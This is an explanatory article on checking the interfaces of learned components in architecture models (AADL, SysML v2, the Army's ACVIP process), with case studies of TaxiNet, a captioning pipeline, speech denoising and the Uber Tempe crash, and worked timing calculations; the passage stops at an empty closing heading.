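# Checking the interactions of learned components in architecture models before a system is built

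## Architecture models and virtual integration

Different organisations build the parts of aircraft, cars and medical devices separately, and many faults first appear during integration, when the parts are joined. Parts that pass their own tests can still fail in combination, because one sends a distance in metres and another reads it as feet, or because a correct value arrives too late. Virtual integration finds some of these faults earlier. Engineers write an architecture model, a machine-readable description of the planned system's components, interfaces and connections, and analyse it for faults before the real parts exist.

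Virtual integration developed in aircraft electronics, for software that programmers wrote to stated requirements. Many newer systems also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Examples include networks that recognise objects in camera images and language models that plan tasks. A learned component has an interface like any other part, but it usually lacks a complete statement of what it does, and much of virtual integration relies on such statements.

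### A small model in AADL

The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) is a standard notation for architecture models of embedded real-time systems, meaning software that runs inside a machine and has to meet deadlines. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published it in 2004. The fragment below is a simplified model of part of a helicopter warning system. A store holds "tracks", the reported positions of threats and obstacles, and a correlator merges reports about the same object.

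```
data Track_Set
end Track_Set;

process Track_Store
  features
    tracks_out: out data port Track_Set
                {Transmission_Type => pull;};
end Track_Store;

process Correlator
  features
    tracks_in: in data port Track_Set
               {Transmission_Type => push;};
  properties
    Period => 1 sec;
end Correlator;

system Awareness
end Awareness;

system implementation Awareness.draft
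  subcomponents
    store:      process Track_Store;
    correlator: process Correlator;
  connections
    c1: port store.tracks_out -> correlator.tracks_in;
end Awareness.draft;
```

`Track_Store` and `Correlator` are components. The ports under `features` form their interfaces, and each port has a data type. The last block places one of each component inside a larger system, and the line that begins `c1` connects them. `Transmission_Type` and `Period` are declared properties, which the modeller asserts and the analysis tools assume to be true.

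A tool can already check some of this description. Both ends of `c1` carry a `Track_Set`, so the types match; if they differed, the tool would report an error. The transmission properties conflict because the store sends data only on request (pull), while the correlator waits for data to arrive (push), so no track would ever move in the finished system. A tool can find this conflict by comparing the two property values, without running any code. The period affects timing, since a track that reaches the store just after the correlator reads from it waits almost a second for the next reading. Given timing figures for every step from sensor to display, a tool can add up the delays and compare the total with the required response time.

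The full language also has component categories for threads, processors, memory, buses and physical devices. A modeller can assign software to hardware and have a tool calculate whether the processor has enough capacity. AADL also separates a component's external view (its type) from its internals (its implementation), so an integrator can analyse a system while some implementations are still blank.

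The better-known Systems Modeling Language (SysML) covers whole systems, including requirements and operating scenarios. *Architecture-Centric Virtual Integration Practice with AADL* (Feiler, 2018) compares SysML, for larger systems, with AADL, for the embedded software within them, and includes a translation between the two. The comparison uses the first version of SysML, which extended a diagram notation for software. The Object Management Group, which maintains the language, adopted a second version in 2025. SysML v2 is built on a small kernel language with formally defined meaning. It adds a textual notation alongside the diagrams and a standard programming interface through which tools read and change models. Engineers can therefore write parts, ports and connections as text similar to the fragment above. The language itself does not define how threads share a processor or how sampled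 data ages, so anyone who wants AADL's timing analyses has to supply those definitions through a library.

### The Army's process

The US Army's version of the practice is the Architecture-Centric Virtual Integration Process (ACVIP). It follows an earlier aerospace industry programme, System Architecture Virtual Integration, whose motto was "Integrate, Analyze, then Build". *Joint Common Architecture (JCA) Demonstration Architecture Centric Virtual Integration Process (ACVIP)* (Boydston, Feiler and colleagues, 2015) describes the intended cycle. The integrator sends suppliers a model of the system it wants. Each supplier returns a model of its own component, which serves as both specification and interface description. The integrator combines the models and runs the analyses. If two models clash, the integrator sends the fault back to the suppliers to correct while it exists only in the models.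 The cycle repeats with more detailed models at each design review.

The more the models contain, the more the analyses can find. *Applying ACVIP for Verification by Analysis during Airworthiness Qualification* (Hudak, 2023) uses the example of an Army rule that primary flight information should reach the pilot with no more than 100 milliseconds of total delay. At the first review, the models contain little more than requirements, so the analysis only checks that the delays allotted to the subsystems are consistent with the overall limit. Later models name the software and hardware, and engineers repeat the calculation with better numbers. Hudak warns that a latency result may assume that no two tasks compete for a resource and that no component deadlocks, fails or comes under attack. Engineers need other analyses to confirm these assumptions.

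Smith, Whillock and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons Learned in Inter-Organization Virtual Integration*, rehearsed the exchange with four isolated teams acting as supplier, integrator, customer and keeper of the authoritative model. The teams could collaborate only through tools chosen in advance, such as the version-control system git. Successive reviews covered processor load, then thread scheduling, then fault trees, which trace a system failure back to combinations of component failures. The exercise showed that organisations can work this way and produced a list of changes that the language needed, but it was less a test of how many faults the workflow catches.

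Suppliers do not always reveal the inside of a component, so an analyst can enter a subsystem as a "black box" with only its message rates and delays. The timing results then hold only if the real subsystem matches those figures. Boydston and colleagues had to do this for several sensors and a display, and they expect this to be common.

### The Joint Common Architecture shadow project

The Army tried parts of the process on a real purchase in 2014. In its Joint Common Architecture Demonstration, it bought the same software component, the Data Correlation and Fusion Manager, from two suppliers, Honeywell and a Sikorsky-Boeing team. The component was to go into a larger system, Modular Integrated Survivability (MIS), which gathers reports of threats and obstacles for the pilot. The correlator and track store in the AADL fragment are simplified versions of the Data Correlation and Fusion Manager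 and MIS, respectively.

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the research company Adventium Labs analysed the purchase in a "shadow" effort alongside the official work. They modelled the MIS architecture, the fusion component and the requirements on both. They had only enough time and money to build two separate models, one for requirements and safety and one for timing, whereas the full process would have refined a single model throughout.

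Boydston and colleagues count around 85 findings, 70 from the requirements analysis and 15 from the timing analysis. Feiler and Hudak (2015), in *Potential System Integration Issues in the Joint Multi-Role (JMR) Joint Common Architecture*, set out many of the requirements findings one by one. Several are mismatches of the kind that component tests miss:

| Point of contact | What the documents contained | Likely result in the built system |
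|---|---|---|
| Passing tracks to the fusion component | The integrator's documents had the component request tracks; one supplier's summary had it wait to receive them | Tracks do not arrive |
| Distance for pilot awareness | 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) in one document, 25 km in another | Two components filter objects by different limits |
| Stale data | A rule for how often to check for staleness, none for how old "stale" is or whose clock decides | One component rejects data that another treats as current |
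| Updates to merged tracks | A series of separate add, replace and delete messages, with no signal that the series is complete | A display reads a half-updated picture |

The first row is the push/pull clash in the AADL fragment.

Calculating the timing of one path adds to what careful reading can show. MIS had to publish merged tracks within 1,600 milliseconds of a threat's appearance. Feiler and Hudak assumed that sensor data arrived every 100 milliseconds and that the fusion component ran once a second. In the worst case, a new observation just misses one run and waits 900 milliseconds for the next, which may then take a full second to finish. Those two delays alone total 1,900 milliseconds, which exceeds the limit. According to the documents, the component also had to make three requests in sequence before it could start, each taking at least 100 milliseconds. Boydston and colleagues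 concluded more mildly that the system could barely meet its requirement in the best circumstances.

Much of this depends on one sentence in the purchase documents, which required the component to correlate 50 tracks "within one second". Feiler and Hudak say it could mean one run per second, five tracks every tenth of a second, or a deadline of one second. The calculation cannot establish which reading is right, but it shows that the choice determines whether the system meets its limit, so someone should settle the meaning before two suppliers interpret it differently.

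The safety analysis found a hazard that can occur without any component failing. If a sensor writes new data into MIS while the fusion component is reading, the fusion component may receive a corrupted mixture of old and new data, and the pilot may then see a false threat or miss a real one.

Much of the benefit came from building the models, before anyone ran a tool. Boydston and colleagues report that they found many defects at this stage because the notation required them to decide whether two terms in two documents meant the same thing. They compare modelling to well-structured document review. This is partly evidence for reading requirements closely, since a team with a good checklist and no AADL might have found some of the same faults.

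As far as the two accounts show, later integration bore out only some of the findings. By the time Boydston and colleagues wrote in 2015, the MIS team had confirmed several findings, and the fusion component's suppliers had encountered some of the same problems. The MIS team dismissed other findings because it had already changed the requirements without the analysts' knowledge. Several more were waiting for integration tests. Boydston and colleagues planned a later comparison of when and how each defect was found. Neither account gives a count of confirmed findings.

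The accounts also conflict on how independent the confirmations were. Boydston and colleagues describe tight control of communication, so that the developers would not be "tipped off" and the analysts could see whether their predictions came true. Feiler and Hudak write that the SEI presented a summary of the issues at the two contractors' kickoff meetings on 14 and 15 July 2014. One contractor raised the latency problem that August, which Feiler and Hudak cite as a sign of the method's value. If the contractor had heard about latency in July, its remark in August confirms rather little. The warning could also have hidden correct predictions, since a supplier may fix a fault that would otherwise have turned up in integration. The project gives good evidence that the method exposes real contradictions in real documents, but weak evidence on how many of them would have survived until integration.

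In *Joint Common Architecture Demonstration Lessons Learned* (2015), the supplier team from Sikorsky and Boeing called the demonstration's model-driven approach partly successful but said it needed significantly more detail than the government had first provided.

### The economic argument

Advocates of virtual integration justify the extra modelling with figures on when faults enter a project and when people find them. A slide in the Software Engineering Institute's training course *Modeling System Architectures using the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL)* (2018) gives the usual figures. Some 70 percent of faults enter during requirements and early system design, but only 3.5 percent are found during those stages. About 80 percent surface after unit testing, in which programmers test each piece of code alone. Integration testing accounts for the largest share, 50.5 percent.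 Feiler said in an interview for SEI Podcasts (2018) that fixing a defect at system integration test costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as fixing it at the start.

The sources behind the slide date from 1981, 2002 and 2004. They describe conventional software, and a learned component's training data does not clearly fit any of their phases. The general pattern is plausible, but the percentages are probably not accurate to the decimal places given.

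Hansson, Helton and Feiler (2018), in *ROI Analysis of the System Architecture Virtual Integration Initiative*, studied the return on the industry programme that ACVIP follows. According to Boydston and colleagues, a 2011 version of the study estimated savings of about $2.4 billion out of $9.2 billion, or roughly 26 percent, for an aircraft with 27 million lines of code. The project is hypothetical, and no one has built the same aircraft with and without virtual integration to compare the costs. Feiler also credits a six-week exercise on the CH-47 helicopter with finding 20 major integration issues and avoiding a 12-month delay in a 24-month programme. The avoided delay also rests on a judgement about what would have happened without the exercise.

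Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Feiler, Lewis, Vestal and Boydston wrote the 2015 paper on the shadow project. Feiler was the lead architect of the AADL standard, Lewis chaired its committee, Vestal had led the development of its predecessor at Honeywell, and Boydston worked for the Army, which was paying for the work. Their expertise made the work possible, and readers can check the contradictions they report against the requirements they cite. The savings are much harder to check. An independent trial comparing a team that models with a similar team that does not would be stronger evidence than any of the figures above.

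### Contracts, and a component that comes without one

The correlator's supplier could promise merged tracks within one second, provided that no request contains more than 50 tracks. Engineers call this a contract, which pairs an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee that applies as long as the assumption holds. If the track store guarantees never to send more than 50 tracks in a request, it satisfies the correlator's assumption. Formal rules can combine many such comparisons into a proof about the whole system. That proof depends on the guarantees of the lowest-level components, which somebody has to justify from the components themselves.

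Reviewers can help provide that justification for hand-written software by comparing the code line by line with the requirement the programmer worked from. Developers of a trained network instead collect examples, such as photographs labelled with the correct answers, and adjust the network's parameters until its outputs come close to those answers. The examples specify what the network should do only on those photographs. Its output on any other photograph depends on the function that training produced, which nobody wrote down beforehand. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) lists this lack of a formal specification as one reason such networks are hard to analyse, along with their size and their sensitivity to small changes in the surroundings.

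The parameters completely specify the network's output for every possible image, but a useful guarantee relates that output to the world outside the network. For example, it would state that when the aircraft is three metres left of the line, the network's estimate is close to three metres. To derive that from the parameters, an engineer would also need a mathematical description of how an aircraft's position, the light and the state of the tarmac produce the pixels of an image. Păsăreanu and colleagues regard an exact model of that kind as difficult, if not impossible, to write.

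Test accuracy does not fill the gap either, because it is an average. Suppose a network gives a wrong answer on 30 of 3,000 test frames, for an accuracy of 99 percent. If the errors are scattered through the recording, each followed at once by a correct answer, a steering system would hardly react. If they come in one unbroken run, for example where a shadow crosses the lane markings, the vehicle steers by false readings throughout. The accuracy is the same in both cases, and it applies only to conditions like those in the test set.

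An experimental system for steering an aircraft along an airport taxiway illustrates the problem, and several research groups have analysed it. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway ahead. From each picture, a 24-layer network named TaxiNet estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and that line. A controller uses both numbers to steer the aircraft back towards the centre. The aircraft then moves according to its dynamics, the physical rules that link steering to motion, and the cycle repeats with a new picture from the new position.

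The main requirement is that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. In the version that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed, this means a cross-track error of at most 8 metres to either side. A second requirement limits the heading error to 35 degrees, because the aircraft would be difficult to manoeuvre back from a sharper angle. Both limits apply to the aircraft's actual position and heading, but the controller receives only TaxiNet's estimates of them. The developers scaled the network's outputs to lie within the safe range, so TaxiNet gives a safe position even when the aircraft has left the taxiway.

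Păsăreanu and colleagues first replaced the camera and network with a simple model that always reports the true position, then searched a simplified version of the system for any sequence of moves that breaks a limit. They found none, so in this version the controller keeps the aircraft within the limits as long as the position estimates are right. A contract for TaxiNet would have to state how wrong its estimates can be, and under what conditions, but training the network did not produce such a statement.

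## How interfaces between learned components fail

TaxiNet passes its estimates to a hand-coded controller. Many systems also feed one network's output into another, so neither network has a complete specification. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) reports that Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, combines 18 learned models. Each model can score well on its own test set even when the connections between models fail.

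### Five kinds of failure

Two connected components may use different formats or interpret the same data differently, as when one sends a length in metres and the other reads it as feet. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) describes a chain of language-model stages that designs optical chips. When the developers used different models for different stages, some trials failed because the design file contained incorrect data fields. The model that selected components could not fit the previous model's output into the file's template. A message can also have the right format but omit information the receiver needs. In *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), Bu, Peng and colleagues divided the work of solving mathematics problems into four stages, each a separate call to a language model. One model, gemma-3-12B, solved 55.5 percent of the problems when every stage received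 the original question, but 15.0 percent when each later stage received only the previous stage's message. In a shorter chain, the first stage listed the quantities in the problem. When it was told to include the relationships between those quantities too, the loss in accuracy fell from 36.5 percentage points to 7.0.

Data can be correct when one component sends it but wrong by the time another uses it. If a detector takes 0.3 seconds to process an image, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time, so the planner receives a distance to a parked van ahead that is 6 metres too long. Messages may also arrive twice. *ArrivalBench* (2026) tests data-processing code that language models write. One model's code checked new events for duplicates against the stored history but not against each other, so it recorded both copies when the same event came twice in one batch.

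Consecutive errors can do more harm than the same number of scattered ones, so an update that makes a component err less often can still cause problems for the component that uses its output. Suppose a tracker uses a detector's output to follow pedestrians through a video, and can bridge gaps of up to three frames. If a new detector misses half as many frames as the old one, but misses them ten in a row, the tracker starts to lose people.

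Sometimes one component disrupts the conditions another needs to work. In 2018 Uber was testing an automated driving system on Volvo cars that already had automatic emergency braking. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so their signals could interfere with each other, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of braking commands. The companies therefore switched off Volvo's system whenever Uber's was driving.

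The last kind of failure is feedback, in which a component's outputs alter its later inputs. If TaxiNet's estimate is off by a metre, the controller steers the aircraft to a slightly wrong position. The next picture, taken from there, may be less like the training pictures and produce a larger error. Test accuracy does not measure this effect, because the pictures in a fixed test set do not depend on the network's earlier answers. Feedback can also run through the surroundings, without any software connection. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a house with separate controllers for the heater, the ceiling fan and the windows, which affect each other through the air in the room. An architecture model that lists only the messages between controllers would show no link between them.

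### Simulated repairs to an image-captioning system

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) measures how errors move through three learned components that together caption photographs. A visual detector chooses words from a 1,000-word vocabulary for what it finds in the image and gives each a confidence score. A language model turns those words into 500 likely captions without access to the image. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and picks one. The system's developers had trained each component separately.

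When an image-captioning system produces a wrong caption, it is often hard to tell which component caused the error. One system captioned a photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had listed a blender with a score of only 0.57, the language model had built an odd sentence from it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score.

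To estimate how a better version of each component would affect the whole system without building one, Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to correct each component's output by hand. For the detector, workers looked at the photograph and added or removed objects and activities. For the language model, they removed captions that made no sense or read badly, without seeing the photograph. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. The researchers put the corrected output back into the system, ran the later components, and had workers rate the final caption. All the corrections and ratings, covering 1,000 photographs, cost $1,850.

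| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The designers had expected improvements to the detector to help most, but correcting the reranker helped more. This is partly due to the experiment's design, since the reranker's output is the final caption and a person was now choosing it. Even so, for 19.2 percent of the photographs, most workers found no good caption among the ten.

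Correcting the activities improved one component but did not improve the system. The language model often could not form a sensible sentence from the corrected verbs and produced, for example, "A woman holding an office". The drop from 57.8 to 57.1 percent is seven photographs in 1,000, too few to show that the corrections did harm.

Individual photographs show more clearly how correcting one component can worsen the system's output. One picture contained a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed "computer", and the system's caption put the bear on top of a computer. Workers removed that word, and the confidence score for "glasses" rose from 0.63 to 1.0. The new caption described a person in glasses holding the bear. Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model rated a bear with glasses as unlikely, so it added a person to wear them.

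Such reversals did not dominate the averages. The gains from correcting each of the three components separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting all three together. The experiment simulated nearly perfect components, but an actual upgrade would remove some errors and introduce others, so its effect is harder to predict.

### Feature interactions

Kästner and colleagues use the captioning system to explain why learned components do not combine like ordinary software. They contrast it with a program that prepares tax returns, in which one part computes income, another computes deductions and a third prints the result. Each part's output is either right or wrong for a given input, so an engineer can find the faulty part by checking them in turn. Repairing it may expose a bug that already existed elsewhere. A captioning component has only an accuracy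 on sample data, with no rule that separates right outputs from wrong ones. The accuracies of the three components do not determine the accuracy of the chain.

They argue that software engineers have met a milder form of this problem before. In the early 1990s, telephone companies added services developed by different teams, such as call forwarding and call waiting. Each worked on its own, but both responded to a second call on a busy line, and nobody had specified which should take priority. Engineers call such a clash a feature interaction.

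Their example from blogging software shows why better specifications do not always solve it. One plugin replaces the text `[:weather:]` with a forecast, and another turns `:]` into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it breaks the weather tag by replacing its last two characters. The plugins' developers could require an untouched blog post as input, but then nobody could use the two together. If they instead accepted any post, however other plugins had altered it, they could promise very little about the result. Similarly, a guarantee for the captioning system's language model would be useless with a real detector if it held only for perfect word lists, and very weak if it had to cover every possible list.

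Kästner and colleagues recommend checking pairs of components for shared resources and conflicting goals, limiting the channels through which components can affect each other, and deciding in advance how to settle conflicts. For example, if several parts of a car propose a speed, the car can take the lowest. The conflict between the Uber and Volvo brakes needed such a rule. It helps that lower speeds are generally safer. The captioning system has no similar ordering for captions, and relies on a reranker that learned from data how to choose between them.

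The paper is an essay and offers no measurements of its own. Kästner and colleagues also acknowledge a limit to its comparison. Engineers can in principle write down what should happen when two telephone services clash, whereas people may disagree about whether a caption is good. A more recent measurement fits their argument. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) tested a detector of faked medical images that repeatedly revised itself. One round of revision introduced seven changes, each of which was safe individually. Together they reversed the detector's balance between real and fake images, leaving it able to recognise 94 percent of real images but only 72 percent of fakes. Ten more rounds did not restore the balance.

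### How a more accurate component can make its neighbour worse

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining the later components, which Nushi and colleagues left unchanged, may not remove the problem. They define a "self-defeating improvement" as an update that makes an upstream model better on its own test but makes a downstream model worse, even after developers retrain the downstream model on the new outputs.

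To explain how this can happen, they divide the downstream model's excess loss, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible system:

```
excess loss = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error
```

Upstream error is the part of the downstream model's error that even an ideal downstream model could not avoid, because the upstream output lacks something it needs. For instance, a network that gets better at separating cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, so a downstream model can no longer use its output to identify breeds. Approximation error arises when the chosen type of downstream model cannot represent the ideal one. If the downstream model can only separate classes with a straight line, more accurate inputs make it perform worse when they lie along a curve. Estimation error arises when training on a limited set of examples fails to find the best model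 of the chosen type. An update can lower the upstream model's loss and still raise any of these three errors.

Wu and colleagues tested a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. One network compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates disparity, or how far each point shifts between the two images. Software converts disparity into distance, and separate networks use the resulting three-dimensional points to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained the old version of the disparity network to minimise errors in distance and the new version to minimise errors in disparity. The average error on the disparity test fell from 1.28 with the old version to 1.21 with the new one.

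The improvement was limited to points within 20 metres of the camera, where the error fell from 1.32 to 1.21. Beyond 20 metres it rose from about 1.1 to 1.2. Errors at long range also matter more. Distance equals a constant divided by disparity, so a small disparity error produces a distance error that grows with the square of the distance. The same disparity error displaces a point 16 times as far at 40 metres as at 10.

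The researchers then trained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each version. The scores below are average precision for three-dimensional boxes, where higher is better.

| Task | Point-RCNN, old → new | Frustum PointNet, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 39.91 → 38.75 | 33.64 → 32.78 |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres | 34.42 → 27.64 | 43.02 → 43.10 |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres, after training only on nearby ones | 30.53 → 34.20 | 44.10 → 46.14 |

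Both car detectors got worse, probably because of upstream error. Most cars are far away, where the new disparity network is less accurate.

The pedestrian result is more surprising because Point-RCNN lost almost seven points even though the test covered only the range in which the new network is more accurate. Frustum PointNet held steady on this measure but fell from 50.49 to 48.29 when Wu and colleagues scored positions from above. They suspected that the outlines of distant pedestrians in the training data had become noisier, making the shape of a person harder to learn. When they retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians alone, both gave better results with the new disparity network. Point-RCNN only returned to about its original score (34.20 against 34.42), while Frustum PointNet exceeded its original score.

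The study uses one dataset and gives a single score for each combination, so the losses of about one point for cars could partly reflect chance in training. The pedestrian evidence is stronger because the researchers proposed a cause, removed it and saw the effect reverse. The new network was better by one measure and worse by another, so it was arguably never simply "more accurate". This is a problem for integrators because a supplier tests a component by one measure, while a neighbouring component may depend on another.

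Correcting one component's errors can also make the system worse if they were cancelling another's. If one distance sensor reads a metre too long and another a metre too short, their average is right. Correcting only the first leaves the average half a metre short. Retraining would easily fix that case, but Wu and colleagues construct one that it cannot fix. Two upstream models pass only yes-or-no answers to a downstream model, and the mistakes of one upstream model happen to carry information that the downstream model uses. Eliminating those mistakes removes the information.

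### Cleaner sound and worse transcripts

Developers of speech recognition systems often put a noise-removal network in front of the recogniser. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) tested one such network with four recognisers on 500 recordings of mock medical consultations, using the original recordings and nine versions with added noise. Noise removal raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and recording version, by between 1.1 and 46.6 percentage points. On recordings with loud hospital background noise, it raised the error rate of OpenAI's Whisper from 8.82 to 25.83 percent.

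The noise-removal network had learned to improve scores that predict how good speech sounds to people. *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition* (2026) gives two common explanations for the damage, which are that such networks add artefacts and that they remove faint speech sounds recognisers use. Recognisers like Whisper have also learned from large amounts of noisy audio, so they may need little help with noise.

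Chondhekar and colleagues work for a company that makes one of the four recognisers, and they tested only one noise remover, with artificially added noise. Other combinations give mixed results, so an integrator has to test the actual pair. In *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026), three noise removers all raised four automatic quality scores, but their effect on recognition depended on the pairing of remover and recogniser. *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) found one front end that consistently reduced word errors. A rival did better on a measure of the speech units it produced but in most cases led to more word errors.

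The integrator may not know that two learned components are interacting. Chondhekar and colleagues point out that operating systems often apply noise suppression by default, before an application receives any sound. An architecture model that begins at the speech recogniser's input would omit the noise suppressor.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB does not say which parts of Uber's software were learned from data, though classifiers of road users usually are. The failure it describes could occur whether or not the parts involved were learned.

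Uber's perception software tracked each object and gave it a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". A path predictor then used the object's class and its tracking history, a record of its earlier positions, to estimate where it would go. The class suggested a goal, so the predictor would normally expect a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane.

Whenever the class changed, the predictor stopped using the tracking history. It also gave no goal to an object in the class "other". It treated such an object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The car's data show what happened to the woman's class and predicted path:

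| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
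| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time her class changed, the software lost the evidence that she was crossing. When the class briefly stayed the same, the predictor had only a very short history, and it predicted a path along the left lane. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, 4.4 seconds after the radar had first detected her. By then, avoiding her required harder braking than the software's limits allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before braking to prevent violent reactions to false alarms.

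The software reported no sensor or system failure on that trip. "Vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" were all permitted values, so a data type check would have passed every message.

The interface was only one of several causes. The NTSB lists the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, and includes Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Volvo's emergency braking might also have done so if it had been on. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

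After the crash, Uber changed the predictor to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It also moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule for the brakes, so that its system and Volvo's could run together. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this version contained other changes, so the simulation does not show how much the preserved history contributed.

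To expose the fault beforehand, an interface requirement would have had to cover a sequence of messages as well as the content of each one. It could have read:

> When a tracked object's class changes, the object keeps its identity and all its earlier timestamped positions, which the path predictor uses. The class "other" means that the object's type is unknown and is not a reason to treat the object as stationary.

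Uber's rule for discarding history contradicts this requirement, so a reviewer comparing the two would have had a good chance of noticing the conflict. The requirement would not have fixed the gap in the predictor itself, which assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

An analyst could also have searched for the fault in a simple model of the connection between the classifier and the predictor. In this model, an object's class could change at any moment, and the analyst would check whether an object can move steadily towards the car's path while the predictor keeps treating it as stationary. This can happen if the class changes often enough. The analyst would need to know the predictor's rule and the list of permitted classes, but not the classifier's accuracy or why it might label a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

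## Checks that need no description of behaviour

An engineer can find many interface faults without knowing how a component turns its inputs into outputs. The checks compare declarations at the two ends of a connection, or add up declared times and loads, so they work on a learned component as on any other. In AADL, many of these checks need only the component's type, which defines everything visible from outside, according to *Formalization of the AADL Run-Time Services with Time* (2025).

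### Types, units and coordinate frames

Many robots use ROS 2, a framework that divides software into programs called nodes, which exchange messages over named channels called topics. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS 2 Robot Architectures* (Damera and Baras, 2026) defines these parts in SysML v2, so that engineers do not have to write their own definitions. The paper's tool stops with an error if the two ends of a modelled connection have different message types. It also warns if their delivery settings are incompatible, for example when a receiver requires lost messages to be sent again and the sender does not offer this.

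Two components can have matching types but use different units. The library gives the distances in a laser scan the type `Real`, with no unit, so a component that reads them as feet passes the check. SysML v2's standard library defines physical quantities, measurement units, coordinate frames and the transformations between frames (Zhang, Li and Yue, 2026, *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2*). A modeller could use it to declare TaxiNet's first output as a length in metres and its second as an angle in degrees. A tool could then report an error if someone connected them the wrong way round, which it could not do if both were plain numbers.

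Networks have some interface details of their own. An image network usually needs pictures of a certain size, with colours in a certain order and brightness on a certain scale. If the camera software sends blue first and the network needs red first, the array still has the right size and type, so the network produces an answer, but for a picture with the wrong colours. Detectors often report classes as numbers, and class 3 may mean "bicycle" in one version and "pedestrian" in the next. A tool can catch such differences only if the modeller declares the colour order or class list at both ends.

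Coordinate frames need the same treatment. If a network reports a van 20 metres ahead of the camera, and the camera sits 2 metres behind the front bumper, the van is 18 metres from the bumper. When both ports declare their frames, a tool can require a conversion between them. The 2-metre offset in that conversion is also a declared value, so somebody has to check it on the real car.

Damera and Baras also generate a monitor that compares the running robot with its model every five seconds. They tested it on a robot with 11 nodes and 11 connections by changing the laser scanner's software to send scans on the wrong topic, then to send text instead of scans, then to use different delivery settings. The monitor reported all three changes, but the test was small and used only kinds of faults the monitor was built to detect.

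The run without planted faults shows how little these checks cover. Damera and Baras used no simulator, and every node sent messages filled with default values. All the nodes and connections were present and every message type matched the model, although no message contained a real measurement. For coordinate frames, the monitor checks only that the topics carrying the transformations exist.

### Adding up delays

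Suppose a car brakes when a network detects an obstacle in a camera image. The camera takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, and the planner, which decides when to brake, runs every 100 milliseconds. In the worst case, an obstacle appears just after the camera takes a picture, and the network's result arrives just after the planner starts a run.

| Step | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next picture | 33 ms |
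| Running the network (inference) | 180 ms |
| Waiting for the planner's next run | 100 ms |
| Applying the brakes (actuation) | 50 ms |
| **Total** | **363 ms** |

At 15 metres per second, the car travels about 5.4 metres before it begins to brake. The total leaves out the planner's computing time, which a fuller model would include. Engineers can also run the calculation backwards before anyone has trained a network. The other steps take 183 milliseconds, so a requirement of 300 milliseconds leaves 117 for the network, which the integrator can give the supplier as a limit.

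The total also assumes that the network is free when the picture arrives. Often it will not be, because the camera's declared rate is 30 pictures a second and the network's is between five and six. If the pictures wait in a queue, about 24 more pile up every second and the delay grows without limit. The software therefore has to discard all but the newest picture. Even then, an obstacle may appear just after the network has started on an older picture, and that run has to finish first. The wait can add as much as 180 milliseconds, which brings the total to 543 milliseconds, or 8.1 metres.

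Checks of processor load and memory work in a similar way. A network that takes 180 milliseconds and runs every 200 milliseconds uses 90 percent of its processor, so a second task that needs 15 percent will not fit. A network with 50 million parameters needs 200 megabytes if each parameter takes four bytes, plus room for intermediate results. Storing each parameter in one byte cuts the 200 megabytes to 50, but the rounding changes the network's outputs, so its developers have to test its accuracy again.

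### Values that someone has to measure

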